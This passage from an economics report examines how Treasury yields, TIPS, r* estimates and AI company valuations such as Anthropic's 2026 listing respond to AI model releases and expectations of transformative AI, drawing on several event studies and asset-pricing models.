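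Lustig, Kung and Paron estimate this effect in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (2026), using rules of thumb from the Congressional Budget Office. If annual productivity growth is 0.1 percentage points lower for a decade, the government loses $572 billion of revenue and saves only $43 billion on Social Security, Medicare and other mandatory programmes. Tax receipts follow incomes, whereas the cost of Medicare depends mostly on how many people turn 65. Faster growth would therefore raise revenue by much more than it raises mandatory spending, leaving more money for bondholders.

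They estimate that an extra 0.1 points of growth would raise the value of US government debt by 1.3 trillion dollars, or about 4%. They give the matching fall in yields as about 70 basis points in one place and 101 in another. The two figures differ because the fall depends on how long the average bond has left to run. A 4% price rise means a fall of about 100 basis points for debt with a duration of four years, and about 70 for a duration of six.

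Lustig, Kung and Paron agree that growth raises the real interest rate, and assume that it does so one for one in the long run. They argue that yields fall because bonds become safer. Of the 101-basis-point fall, they attribute 39 points to lower expected inflation, 44 to a smaller term premium (the extra return investors want for tying up money in long bonds), and 17 to the convenience of holding a safe asset. Lower expected inflation would not affect TIPS yields.

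The calculation doesn't extend to transformative AI. By the same method, half a point of extra growth would add 6.5 trillion dollars, about a fifth of the debt's value, and yields would have to fall by 3.5 to 5 points. That is most of the yield on an ordinary ten-year Treasury bond, and bondholders' worries about American public finances can't account for that much of it. Once those worries are gone, further growth can only push the real rate up. Safer debt could mask the effect of a modest acceleration on interest rates, but hardly the effect of one of 30%.

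Politicians may also spend the windfall. Lustig, Kung and Paron note that the tax cuts of 2001 and 2003 used up the surpluses of the late 1990s within a couple of years. *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US*, a Brookings Institution working paper, adds that longer lives would raise pension costs, displaced workers would need support, and capital is taxed at lower rates than wages. Higher interest rates and an AI arms race could also increase government spending. Yet even in its most severe scenario, with permanent job losses and nearly all the gains going to capital owners, a separate paper by the economist Douglas Elmendorf and co-authors puts federal debt in 2056 at about 126% of GDP instead of 175%, as The Center Square reports. AI therefore seems fairly likely to improve public finances, though the size of the improvement is uncertain.

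A credit default swap insures against a borrower's default, so swaps on a government's debt should become cheaper when its finances improve. Andrews and Farboodi found no strong pattern in the price of five-year swaps on US debt around AI model releases. This is only mild evidence against the fiscal explanation, because the swaps do not cover losses from inflation and five years may be too short to reflect a change in the 2040s.

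### Whether money keeps its value

In all the models so far, an extra dollar matters less to someone who already has plenty. Philip Trammell showed in 2023 that this need not hold if inventors keep creating new things to buy. Suppose that in 2045 a company starts selling a treatment that adds ten healthy years to a person's life. People who already had every comfort available in 2044 would then have an important new use for money. Investors who foresaw this would keep saving, so faster growth would leave interest rates unchanged. Chow and colleagues accept this as an exception to their argument.

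Nicholas Decker's version, in the essay on Marginal Revolution, concerns better goods as well as new ones. If televisions improve while their price stays the same, a dollar buys more enjoyment, and people may want to save more. Whether they do depends on σ. Suppose a good of double quality is as useful as two old ones, and a household's spending doesn't change. After quality doubles, an extra dollar is worth 2^(1−1/σ) times as much to the household as before. That is 41% more if σ is 2, the same if σ is 1, and half as much if σ is 0.5. Each dollar buys more, but the household is also better supplied, so it values additional goods less. Decker's conclusion that rates could fall therefore requires σ to be above 1, towards the upper end of the range economists use.

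A participant in the online discussion *AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates* replied that new goods have historically slowed the decline in the value of extra spending but not stopped it. In that view, low rates are still evidence, though not proof, that most investors do not expect rapid growth soon. This seems the fairest reading, but it could be wrong about AI, which might speed up invention more than the production of existing goods.

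People may also care mainly about how they compare with others. Chow and colleagues consider the extreme case in which people care only about the gap between their own spending and the average. If everyone's spending rises by 100,000 dollars, someone who spent 10,000 more than the average still does, so an extra dollar matters to them as much as before and growth has no effect on the interest rate. Chow and colleagues reply that most people also care about what they consume, so growth would still raise rates, though by less.

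The objection also depends on how people compare their spending with others'. Suppose they have log utility over the ratio of their spending to the average. An extra dollar changes that ratio by less as everybody gets richer, so they have the same reason to save less as in the ordinary Ramsey rule.

### Extinction and survivable disasters

The prediction that extinction risk raises rates is more robust. It held in every family of models that Chow and colleagues considered, and new goods or rivalry with neighbours cannot change it, because neither would matter after extinction. Maresca's two models and Caballero's model leave out extinction, but adding it would raise the rate in all three by making people discount the future more heavily. The effect may be smaller than in the Ramsey rule, where a 1% yearly chance of extinction raises the rate by one percentage point. In Caballero's example,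 the same risk would raise it by about 0.4 points if wealth stayed the same.

*Pricing Transformative AI* (2025), an earlier version of Andrews and Farboodi's paper, treated extinction and unlimited abundance as equivalent for asset prices. They are no longer equivalent if new goods keep money valuable however rich people become. In that case, expecting abundance would leave yields unchanged, so a jump in yields caused by AI would be a sign that investors feared extinction.

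Most people who worry about AI also imagine disasters that humanity would survive, and the risk of these lowers interest rates. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that AI causes a catastrophe that halves everyone's consumption, but the government still repays its debts. With log utility, a bond's payment would be worth twice as much to the survivors, so this risk lowers the interest rate by about one point. A 1% annual chance of extinction raises the rate by about the same amount, so an investor who saw both risks would want about the same interest as one who saw neither. If σ is 0.5, the risk of the survivable disaster lowers the rate by about three points, which more than offsets the effect of the extinction risk.

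Theory firmly links extinction risk to interest rates, but the effect may not show up in bond yields unless investors think an AI disaster would almost certainly kill everyone.

### How to tell the explanations apart

Bond yields alone will probably never show which of these explanations is right, because several of the models are consistent with nearly any yield. But the models also make predictions about other things.

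| Explanation | Real yields if investors expect faster growth | What else should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Ramsey rule (Chow and colleagues) | Rise at long maturities | Households of all kinds save less |
| Risk (Wachter and Wachter) | Rise slightly | Investors want about 3 points more from shares than before, relative to bonds |
| Workers without shares (Maresca 2026) | Fall slightly at every maturity | Workers whose jobs AI threatens save more, in safe assets |
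| Race to own capital (Maresca 2025) | Rise steeply, even for one-year loans | Households save more and buy shares and property instead of bonds |
| Savings glut (Caballero) | Rise for the next few years, fall for later ones | Owners of capital take a growing share of income |
| Safer public debt (Lustig, Kung and Paron) | Fall for US government bonds | Yields on other safe borrowers' bonds do not fall with them |
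| New goods (Trammell) | Stay the same | People save as much as before while getting richer |

Data on household saving would distinguish the models best, because they differ on who saves and why. If people in the occupations most exposed to AI were building up bank deposits and government bonds faster than others with similar incomes, that would favour Maresca's 2026 model, whereas share purchases would favour the 2025 model. The comparison would need to account for workers also saving more when they fear an ordinary recession.

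Bond yields at different maturities offer a quicker test, since markets quote them every day. An investor who buys a ten-year bond and sells a five-year one in effect locks in an interest rate for the five years in between, called a forward rate. Caballero's model implies that good news about AI should raise forward rates for the near future and lower them for later years. If they fell for all years, heavy investment followed by a savings glut could not fully explain the response.

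The fiscal explanation is the easiest to check because it applies only to the federal government. A company with a top credit rating gains little from higher federal income tax receipts. If its borrowing costs fell as much as the government's whenever AI news arrived, investors would have to be responding to something other than the federal budget.

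## How bond yields have moved on AI news

The level of a bond yield is hard to interpret because nobody knows what it would be if investors had never heard of transformative AI. A change over a few days is easier to interpret. The age of the population and the size of the national debt barely change in that time, so they cannot explain a drop in the yield, but the release of an important AI model during those days might.

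An inflation report or a central banker's speech in the same week could also explain a move in yields around a model release. An event study reduces this problem by averaging over many releases, since unrelated news should push yields up about as often as down. If a yield moves at random by about 6 basis points a day, it will typically drift by about 33 over the 31 trading days centred on a release, enough to hide any plausible effect of a single model. The average over 30 separate releases will typically drift by only about 6 basis points, so an average effect of 15 would stand out. That drift rises to almost 9 basis points with a 61-day window and falls to about 2 with a three-day window.

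AI news moves yields only if it surprises investors. If they expected a model exactly as good as the one released, they have no reason to trade on its release, however impressive the model is.

### Thirty model releases

For the July 2026 version of their study, Andrews and Farboodi chose 30 dates, from the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 to December 2025, on which OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or xAI released a major version of its main model. These four companies ranked most consistently near the top of Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers from different models. Sixteen of the 30 dates fall in 2025.

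Yields fell by an average of more than ten basis points at some maturities, measured from 30 trading days before a release, and stayed lower for about six weeks after it. Most of the fall began 10 to 15 trading days before the release. Yields fell on TIPS as well as on ordinary Treasury bonds, so lower expected inflation cannot be the whole explanation. *Pricing Transformative AI*, Andrews and Farboodi's first version of the study, used 15 releases from 2023 and 2024 and found falls of more than 12 basis points. Doubling the number of releases did not change the direction of the result, and the size is similar.

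The releases come so close together that, with windows of 30 trading days on either side of each one, an average trading day in 2025 fell into almost four windows. Andrews and Farboodi handle this with a regression that estimates the typical change in yields for every day of the window. For example, 20 March 2025 came 15 trading days after GPT-4.5 and three before Gemini 2.5. The regression treats that day's change in yields as the sum of the typical change 15 days after a release, the typical change three days before one, and noise. Adding up the typical changes for every day of the window gives the total effect. This works only if the effects of different releases add together and every release has the same effect. Andrews and Farboodi acknowledge that it is an imperfect solution.

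They then tested in two ways whether falls of this size could be luck. In the first test, they drew random dates from each calendar year 5,000 times and counted how often these produced a change as large as the real dates did. This assumes that release dates within a year are effectively random, which would be wrong if one company's release hurried its rivals. The second test allowed for that by keeping the release dates fixed and shifting the yield record backwards and forwards by up to 199 trading days. Because it needed later yield data, it left out every release after 7 July 2025.

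Each test gives a p-value, the probability of a change at least this large if releases had no effect. For the ten-year Treasury yield and a window of 15 days on either side of a release, the p-value was below 0.005 with random dates and 0.04 with shifted yields. With 30 days on either side, the p-values were 0.04 and 0.19. Testing a dozen maturities will probably produce at least one low p-value by chance, so Andrews and Farboodi also calculated p-values that correct for this.

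| Releases | Trading days on either side | p-value, random dates | p-value, shifted yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 15 | 0.039 | 0.080 |
| All 30 | 30 | 0.132 | 0.150 |
| 17 that brought forecasts of general AI forward | 15 | 0.007 | 0.030 |
| 17 that brought forecasts of general AI forward | 30 | 0.040 | 0.120 |
| 13 that pushed forecasts of general AI back | 15 | 0.976 | 1.000 |
| 13 that pushed forecasts of general AI back | 30 | 0.744 | 1.000 |

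Across all 30 releases, the evidence is fairly strong for the shorter window and weak for the longer one, which Andrews and Farboodi prefer. Some weakening is normal, because a longer window lets in more unrelated news. It would be worrying if they had picked the shorter window after seeing which worked better, but they had already used 15 days in the first version of their paper.

### Releases that brought forecasts forward

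Because an AI release can disappoint, Andrews and Farboodi used forecasts from Metaculus to separate good news about progress from bad. More than 1,900 people there have predicted when a company will announce the first general AI system. To count, a single system must pass a demanding Turing test, have general robotic abilities and do well on a set of knowledge tests. Andrews and Farboodi counted a release as good news if the median predicted date moved closer over the 15 trading days on either side of it.

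Yields fell mainly around the 17 releases that brought the forecast forward. They changed little around the 13 that pushed it back, and no p-value there came near the usual threshold of 0.05. That contrast alone doesn't prove that the two groups differ, because an effect is harder to detect in a smaller group. A better test compares the size of the changes across all 30 releases. Andrews and Farboodi ranked the releases by how far the forecast moved and by how far yields moved. In the shorter window, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.50 for the ten-year Treasury yield and 0.61 for the ten-year TIPS yield, with a corrected p-value of 0.003. In the longer window, the correlations dropped to 0.15 and 0.22, which chance could easily produce.

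If good news lowers yields, bad news should raise them, but it did not. Andrews and Farboodi think the supposedly bad releases may have been mildly good news. A different Metaculus question asks whether AI will match human intelligence before 2040. The probability that it will still rose by an average of half a percentage point around the 13 disappointing releases, compared with 1.3 points around the other 17. Nearly all of these changes date from 2022 and 2023, because forecasters have since put the probability above 95%, leaving little room for it to rise.

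The larger weakness is the use of Metaculus forecasts as a proxy for bond traders' beliefs. The two groups may interpret the same release differently, and forecasters may be slower to update because they risk no money. If a release changed traders' views about who will profit from AI, forecasts on a question about robotic abilities would not capture that change.

### Luck, leaks and other news

With only thirty releases, one or two could distort the average. GPT-4 and Anthropic's first Claude model both came out on 14 March 2023, four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed and investors rushed into safe bonds. Andrews and Farboodi therefore repeated the analysis, leaving out each release in turn, then each possible pair and each possible set of three. The falls around the good-news releases remained in every case, though in some they were no longer statistically significant.

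Companies might also release models at times when yields tend to fall for other reasons. To test this, Andrews and Farboodi replaced their random dates with the dates of Federal Reserve meetings, technology conferences, inflation, employment and retail sales reports, and auctions of long-term Treasury bonds. The fall in long-term yields around good-news releases was still unusually large. At longer maturities, the fall remained when they controlled for surprises in economic data, stock market volatility and the tone of the news. Good-news releases came with lower yields in 2023, 2024 and 2025, while the results for other releases varied from year to year. When they added 14 models from Meta and DeepSeek, the pattern held but was less significant.

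The fall in yields may start before a release because some people see models before the public does. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, had GPT-4.5 a week before its release, and the British and American AI safety institutes tested OpenAI's o1 in advance. Markets can also react late. Nvidia's shares slumped on 27 January 2025, a week after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, and press reports blamed the model. Early access and late reactions are both reasons to use a wide window, though this also lets in more unrelated news. If information leaks before the window opens, the estimated effect will be too small.

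The size of the effect is harder to accept. Thirty separate falls of ten basis points would lower yields by three percentage points. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2026) calculated that the releases in an earlier version of the study implied long-term yields 1.5 points lower than they would otherwise have been, when yields averaged about 4.25%. That could be true if other forces were pushing yields up, but it means that AI repeatedly surprised investors in the same direction for three years. A trader who noticed the pattern could have bought long-term bonds before each expected release, which should have weakened the pattern.

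### Which belief changed

Investors seem to react to AI models, but in the opposite direction from what Chow, Halperin and Mazlish predicted. Andrews and Farboodi used a simplified model to calculate how far expected growth or the perceived risk of extinction would have to fall to explain this reaction. They looked at forward rates beginning ten years ahead.

Slower expected growth lowers all these rates by the same amount, whereas uncertainty about long-run growth lowers the more distant rates more. The rates fell by an average of about 0.098 percentage points per release, and the fall was about the same at every distance, so uncertainty explains almost none of it.

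The model sets σ to 0.5, so each point of growth adds two points to the interest rate. A fall of 0.098 points therefore means investors lowered their forecast of annual consumption growth by 0.049 points per release, or 1.47 points over all 30. If they had started from the 1.8% growth that Chow and colleagues assume for a world without transformative AI, they would now expect about 0.3%. That large a drop in response to three years of AI progress seems implausible.

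The alternative is that each release lowered the annual probability of extinction, or of an abundance so great that money no longer matters, by 0.098 percentage points, for a total of 2.93 points across all the releases. In that case, because a probability can't fall below zero, investors in 2022 must have put it at 2.93% or more for each year from 2032 onwards, which is about a 45% chance over 20 years. Almost nobody thinks bond investors considered these outcomes that likely when ChatGPT came out.

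A change in the perceived risk of extinction also cannot explain the price movements on its own. Suppose an ordinary Treasury bond costs 60 dollars and a TIPS bond that matures on the same day costs 75. Both would be worthless after extinction, so if the chance of extinction before they mature fell from 10% to 5%, both prices would rise by 5.6% and the ordinary bond would still cost 80% as much as the TIPS bond. Around the 30 releases, however, ordinary bonds maturing in nine years or more became more expensive relative to TIPS. Investors must therefore have changed their expectations about futures in which people survive and money still matters. They may have come to expect lower long-run inflation.

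The data also give some clues about the explanations in which yields fall even though investors expect faster growth. Around good-news releases, yields on highly rated corporate bonds also fell, and the gap between them and Treasury yields did not widen. This counts against the fiscal explanation, though not decisively, because good news about AI may also make companies' debts safer. TIPS yields fell most at the shortest maturities, where Caballero's savings glut would have raised them.

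### Open-weight models

Almost all the models in Andrews and Farboodi's main sample are closed, meaning the company keeps the model on its own computers and charges for access. Anyone can download, modify and run an open-weight model. If bond traders care about how capable AI is becoming, both kinds should move yields in the same direction, because the technology is similar. Björkegren tested this with 47 releases up to August 2025, 24 closed and 23 open, including models from Meta, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

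The yield on 30-year Treasury bonds fell by 13 to 18 basis points around closed releases and rose by 11 to 15 around open ones, measured from 15 trading days before a release to 15 after it. The TIPS yield moved in the same directions but by less, falling by 7 to 10 basis points and rising by 7 to 9. When Björkegren pooled all the releases, the effect was close to zero. In that larger sample, three years of AI news would have left yields roughly where they were, which mostly removes the cumulative puzzle.

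The rise around open releases is less certain than the result for closed releases. Its p-values were between 0.04 and 0.08, against 0.01 or less for closed releases, and in some of Björkegren's checks it was within the range that random dates could produce. The difference between open and closed releases was more robust. It remained in windows of five, 15 and 30 days and when Björkegren left out individual pairs of releases, though it was not always statistically significant.

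Open models also tend to be less capable than closed ones, and many come from China. Björkegren sorted the releases by each model's Arena score, by its distance from the best model of the day, and by whether an open model was Chinese, but none of these explained the pattern. The direction of the Metaculus forecasts, which Andrews and Farboodi used to sort releases in their study, didn't explain it either. The two studies use different samples and methods, but a result that depends this much on which models are included is not yet secure.

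Björkegren suggests that open models might raise interest rates by letting many more companies invest in their own AI, which increases the demand for funds. Investors may also think that open and closed models will spread the gains differently or carry different risks of catastrophe. Or the release dates may coincide with unrelated market movements. The first possibility is the biggest problem for anyone using yields to estimate AI timelines, because yields would then respond to who builds data centres and how they pay for them, and only indirectly to how close transformative AI is.

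### Why the natural rate has risen since 2020

Real interest rates have risen during the years of fastest AI progress, which is odd if AI news lowers yields. Christensen and Rudebusch investigated this in August 2026 using the natural rate, r*. Their four models separate the short-term real rate investors expect from the term premium, and they defined r* as the average short-term real rate expected between five and ten years ahead. The four estimates differ by about a percentage point, but all rose from a low in 2020 or 2021.

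To find out when r* rose, Christensen and Rudebusch added up its changes from the day before to the day after each event, separately for 52 pieces of federal budget news, 26 AI model releases and the Federal Reserve's regular meetings. The table gives the change in r* from its low to September 2025, in basis points.

| | All days | Budget news | AI releases | Fed meetings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range of the four models | +96 to +147 | +17 to +34 | −35 to −23 | −39 to −6 |
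| Average | +116 | +23 | −28 | −23 |

The natural rate (r*) fell by 23 to 35 basis points around AI releases while rising overall. The fall was statistically significant at the 10% level in three of the four models, and one or two dates did not account for it. Budget news explains a fifth of the rise, but this is probably an overestimate because the list of budget events is broad. Almost all of the long decline in yields before 2020 happened around Fed meetings, but the rise since then did not. Together, AI, budget and Fed news lowered r* slightly, so all of the rise came on other days.

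Only part of the fall in yields around AI releases was a fall in r*. The forward real rate for the same years, five to ten years ahead, fell by about 63 basis points in total. According to the four models, between a third and a little over half of this fall came from a lower expected rate. The rest came from a smaller term premium, as Lustig, Kung and Paron would expect.

Christensen and Rudebusch chose short windows because unrelated news can contaminate long ones, and they doubt that statistical controls fully remove it. Investors with money at stake also have good reason to work out quickly what a release means. The ten-year Treasury yield fell by almost 4 basis points per release within three days. This is smaller than the fall Andrews and Farboodi found, but it shows that the fall cannot simply be an accident of their long windows. Lustig, Kung and Paron report falls of 6.6 basis points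 over three days and 9.0 over 15 days for an earlier list of 17 releases. These studies do not independently confirm one another, because they use largely the same release dates, though Christensen and Rudebusch corrected the date of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash from 30 January 2025 to 11 December 2024.

Short windows around model releases can miss some of AI's effect on yields. As Christensen and Rudebusch acknowledge, investors may also learn about AI from earnings calls, rumours and watching colleagues use it. If fund managers raised their growth forecasts a little every month as more of the companies they own reported that AI had cut their costs, yields would gradually rise, but an event study of model releases would not detect the effect. The fall in r* around releases therefore does not rule out AI as a cause of the rise in r* between them.

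Christensen and Rudebusch call the rise a puzzle and consider global causes, because r* seems to have risen in many countries. Asian exporters and oil producers may be buying fewer Western bonds as trade and finance fragment. After the inflation of 2021 and 2022, lenders may want more compensation for the risk that it will return. Countries are also investing in cleaner energy, though some have cut back.

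### Data centres, shareholders and deficits

AI can raise interest rates even if nobody expects explosive growth, because companies borrow to build data centres. Horwich (2026), in *How is AI influencing interest rates?*, reports that the five largest investors spent about 200 billion dollars in 2024 and may spend almost a trillion in 2027, compared with about 5.5 trillion for all private investment in the United States. But total private investment has stayed roughly flat as a share of GDP since 2018, largely because high interest rates have held back housing. The AI boom has so far replaced other investment more than it has added to it.

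Spending by shareholders is a second source of pressure. American share prices rose by 80% between the launch of ChatGPT and July 2026, and economists estimate that people spend about three cents a year of each extra dollar of stock wealth. Alisdair McKay of the Minneapolis Fed estimates that the resulting consumption is between 0.5% and 1% of GDP. Horwich adds that data centres are making memory chips, steel and electricity more expensive, which may persuade central banks to keep interest rates higher.

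Horwich reports that the US personal saving rate has generally fallen since AI caught the public's attention and is near a historic low. This is evidence against one explanation for falling yields, that workers who fear for their jobs are building up safe savings. Anxious workers could still be saving more if wealthy shareholders' spending hides it in the total.

AI companies' borrowing may itself matter most for long-term bonds. De Vere, Ramaswamy and Searls (2026), in *How AI Debt Financing Impacts Duration Supply and Interest Rates*, expect these companies to keep issuing large amounts of long-term debt, which investors have to hold alongside the government's. The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026) reports that strategists at the bank ING attribute about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields to AI, mostly through expectations of growth,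 and rank inflation and government deficits ahead of it. Brooks (2026), in *Is the AI Buildout Pushing Up Yields?*, supports the view that the deficit is to blame, using data on saving and investment across the American economy which show that companies as a whole are much less short of their own funds than in the technology boom around 2000.

None of these forces would show up in a study of model releases, since companies borrow and build all year round. They also make it harder to tell from a move in yields whether the news was good or bad. On 15 October 2026 the ten-year Treasury yield fell by 9 basis points to 5.10%, even though two inflation reports had come in higher than expected. Yardeni (2026), in *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields*, attributes this to doubts that the AI boom could last, after the bonds of CoreWeave, a data-centre company, fell below 80 cents on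 the dollar. One day is weak evidence, and long-term yields hardly moved in the November sell-off that Brooks described. But the fall was about as large as the one Andrews and Farboodi found around the average model release, and if Yardeni is right, it came from investors losing confidence in AI.

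## What the share prices of AI companies reveal

Five weeks after CoreWeave's bonds slumped, Anthropic became the first major AI laboratory to list its shares on a stock exchange. Anthropic is unprofitable under standard accounting rules, but Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation*, reports that it raised 81 billion dollars, more than any earlier Wall Street listing. It sold the shares at 83 dollars each. On 19 November 2026, the first day of trading, they opened at 111.50 dollars and closed at 97.17, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

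OpenAI remains private. In September its investors offered to value it at $1.2 trillion, below the $1.5 trillion it wanted, according to *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation* (Dina, 2026). By November it was valued at $1.25 trillion, according to *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026). The table adds some of the listed companies that Sarkar and Wells (2026) studied in *Is There an AI Bubble?*.

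| Company | Value in trillions of dollars | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 4.49 | March 2026 |
| Alphabet | 3.71 | March 2026 |
| Microsoft | 3.02 | March 2026 |
| TSMC | 1.80 | March 2026 |
| Anthropic | 1.75 | 19 November 2026 |
| OpenAI (private) | 1.25 | November 2026 |

Investors clearly expect AI to make a lot of money, but these values do not require transformative AI. Suppose investors buy a laboratory for $1.5 trillion, want a 10% annual return and receive no dividends. In ten years the company has to be worth about $3.9 trillion. If its shares then sell for 25 times annual profit, it has to earn about $156 billion a year. That would be an enormous profit, but it is well under 1% of current world output, and a company could earn it by selling useful software in an economy growing 2% a year.

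Buyers might also pay 1.5 trillion dollars if they thought the company had a 5% chance of being worth 78 trillion in ten years and would otherwise fail. An observer cannot tell from the price alone whether buyers expect an ordinary success or see a small chance of a transformation.

### Growth also raises the discount rate

It is even harder to interpret the value of the whole stock market. If dividends grow at a constant rate g and investors want a return of r, then

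price / dividend = 1 / (r − g)

With r at 6% and g at 2%, shares cost 25 times their annual dividend. If growth rose to 3% and nothing else changed, they would cost 33 times. But under the Ramsey rule, faster growth also raises r. If dividends grow as fast as consumption, there is no risk, and impatience (ρ) is 2%, then whether faster growth raises share prices relative to dividends depends on σ, people's willingness to move consumption between now and later.

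| σ | Price/dividend at 2% growth | Price/dividend at 3% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25 | 20 |
| 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 100 | 200 |

When σ is 1, faster growth leads investors to discount future profits more heavily, by exactly enough to cancel the effect of that growth on share prices. When σ is 0.5, each extra percentage point of growth adds two points to the interest rate, so news of faster growth lowers share prices.

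Economists disagree about which row is right. Chow and colleagues note that macroeconomists usually assume a σ below 1, while those who study asset prices usually assume one above 1. They also cite an estimate of 0.1, from the choices of mortgage borrowers, which in this example would make share prices fall by almost a third. (One sentence in their 2023 paper gives the condition backwards, but this example is right.)

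The effect of transformative AI could be much larger. Suppose investors become certain that growth will stay at 2% for ten years and then jump permanently to 30%. If σ is 0.5, the ratio falls from 25 to about 10, so the stock market loses more than half its value. If σ is 1, the ratio doesn't change. If σ is 2, the formula gives no finite price, because it assumes that 30% growth lasts forever.

Extinction would make every share worthless, so fear of it can offset the rise in share prices that expected growth would cause. With σ at 2, a rise in growth from 2% to 3% doubles the ratio from 100 to 200, but a 0.5% yearly chance of extinction would bring it back to 100. Nvidia's shares and the S&P 500 index barely moved around the model releases that Andrews and Farboodi studied, which could mean either that investors learned little or that opposing effects cancelled out.

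Risk also holds prices down. In Wachter and Wachter's model, AI raises the return investors want from shares by about 3.5 percentage points in total, so dividends would have to grow that much faster to keep share prices where they were. They use the value of the whole stock market to estimate the chance of an AI productivity boom after 2029, but the estimate depends on their assumptions about σ and risk.

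The prices of land and copper are also hard to interpret. Chow and colleagues point out that land and copper could become extremely valuable if AI replaced workers but still needed sites and materials. However, higher interest rates and the risk of extinction would lower their prices.

### Which companies would keep the gains

A single company's value also depends on how much of the gain from AI it keeps. Suppose AI saves the world's businesses 10 trillion dollars a year. If only one laboratory can provide it, that laboratory can charge them most of what they save. If five laboratories offer equally good models, they may undercut one another until prices barely cover their costs, and the businesses and their customers keep almost all the savings. Investors could then be sure that transformative AI was coming and still pay little for the laboratories' shares.

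Governments and the companies themselves may also limit profits. When Chow and colleagues wrote their paper, OpenAI had promised to cap its investors' returns, and other researchers had proposed that laboratories commit to giving away profits above some threshold. A government might nationalise a company whose technology had become very powerful. Investors who expected such limits would pay less for the shares, however capable they thought the technology would become.

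Someone in 1900 who foresaw the importance of the car would still have had to pick the right manufacturer. The companies that succeed may also not be publicly traded yet. Anthropic's listing removes part of this problem, but OpenAI does not plan to go public until next year.

Anthropic's first day of trading also shows how imprecise these prices can be. The company was worth 1.5 trillion dollars at the offer price and about 2 trillion at the opening price the next morning. Overnight news about AI is unlikely to explain the difference. Anthropic had sold 980 million shares, only about a twentieth of the company, and short sellers had to borrow from that small pool. Prices in such a market mostly reflect the views of optimists. Even so, the valuation at the offer price was below the 2 trillion dollars that some had expected earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement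 Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026).

### Shares as insurance against AI

Some people may buy AI shares because they are afraid of AI. A translator who expects to lose her job could buy shares in the companies that would replace her, so that any profit would offset some of her lost income. If many people did this, AI shares would become expensive even though the buyers expected AI to make them worse off.

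*Hedging the Singularity* (Chen 2026) models this kind of demand. In the model, there is a small chance each year of a sudden advance in AI, which Chen calls a negative singularity. It raises total consumption by 50% but halves the typical household's share, leaving the household with 25% less than before. Dividends from AI companies rise to 3.2 times their previous level, while other companies' dividends rise by 20%.

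If the chance is 1% a year, the possible payment of $3.20 is worth 3.2 cents on average. But the money would arrive when the household was poorer, and with the risk aversion Chen assumes, each dollar would then matter about three times as much. The household would therefore pay about ten cents for this chance, much as a homeowner pays more for earthquake insurance than the average payout.

| Yearly chance of a singularity | AI shares (price/dividend) | Other shares (price/dividend) |
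|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.4 | 9.8 |
| 0.5% | 15.5 | 11.1 |
| 1% | 26.5 | 13.3 |
| 1%, with a one-in-five risk that it causes extinction | 20.5 | 12.0 |

AI shares can cost twice as much as other shares, relative to dividends, even when investors see only a 1% yearly chance of a singularity. An observer who ignored the shares' value as insurance would conclude that investors thought a singularity was much more likely. The last row shows that the premium shrinks if investors fear extinction, because the shares can't insure people who don't survive.

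The premium depends on households being unable to buy shares in the private companies that would gain most, so Anthropic's listing is a rough test of the theory. If Chen is right, letting ordinary investors buy shares in an AI lab should reduce the premium on other AI shares, though a twentieth of one company may be too little to have a visible effect. Government help for displaced workers would also reduce the premium, because those workers would need less insurance.

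The evidence for the theory is still thin. Chen notes that the technology-heavy NASDAQ index has risen about 50% more than the S&P 500 since 2015, but acknowledges that faster profit growth explains part of this. AI agents wrote most of the paper from Chen's outline, and Chen says one result, on whether households would want to block AI development, is wrong as written, though the figures in the table do not depend on it. Portfolio data would be better evidence, because if the theory is right, people whose jobs AI threatens should own more AI shares than others with similar incomes.

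### Booms and crashes in earlier revolutions

Shares in companies with an important new technology have often soared and then crashed. Pástor and Veronesi (2009), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices*, argue that this can happen even if investors are rational. At first the technology is a small experiment whose failure would barely affect the rest of the economy, so investors who own a little of many companies demand little extra return for that risk. Good results then raise expected profits and share prices.

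Good results also make it more likely that the whole economy will adopt the technology. Everyone's wealth would then depend on how productive it turned out to be. Investors cannot avoid that risk by spreading their money, so they want a higher return, which lowers share prices. Shortly before adoption this effect becomes the stronger one, and the shares fall even though the technology is succeeding. Investors in the model never expect the crash, which looks predictable only in hindsight because historians study the technologies that succeeded.

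Pástor and Veronesi tested the theory on the internet and on American railways. The NASDAQ index quadrupled between 1996 and March 2000 and had fallen back to its 1996 level by October 2002. Productivity growth then rose from about 1% a year to 2.5% by 2004. Railway shares fell by 58.3% between June 1853 and October 1857, while other shares fell by 33.9%, yet the railway network more than tripled during the 1850s, from 9,021 miles to 30,626.

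Gutierrez and Ready (2026), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited*, found that the crash in the theory occurs only if the economy must decide whether to adopt the technology on one fixed date. Just before that date, a little good news can change the expected adoption date from "never" to "now", so risk jumps. When companies can adopt at any time, the same news only brings the expected date slightly closer. Risk then rises gradually, and share prices climb until adoption. Pástor and Veronesi had reported similar results for the version with flexible timing, but they had looked at the ratio of share prices to the companies' accumulated capital, which can fall while share prices rise.

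The internet crash does not fit the theory well either. The theory says that shares fall while profits are still improving, but Gutierrez and Ready found that the profitability of internet-era companies fell along with their shares. Profits and share prices of AI companies rose together between October 2022 and December 2025. By then AI was already spreading through the economy, so under the theory their shares should have begun to fall, though nobody can measure precisely how likely investors thought full adoption was.

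Whatever caused the earlier crashes, they show that a fall in share prices is weak evidence against a technology's importance. An investor who concluded in 2002 that the internet would matter little would have been badly wrong. The high prices of early 2000 predicted the internet's importance better than they predicted the profits of the companies building it.

### Is there an AI bubble?

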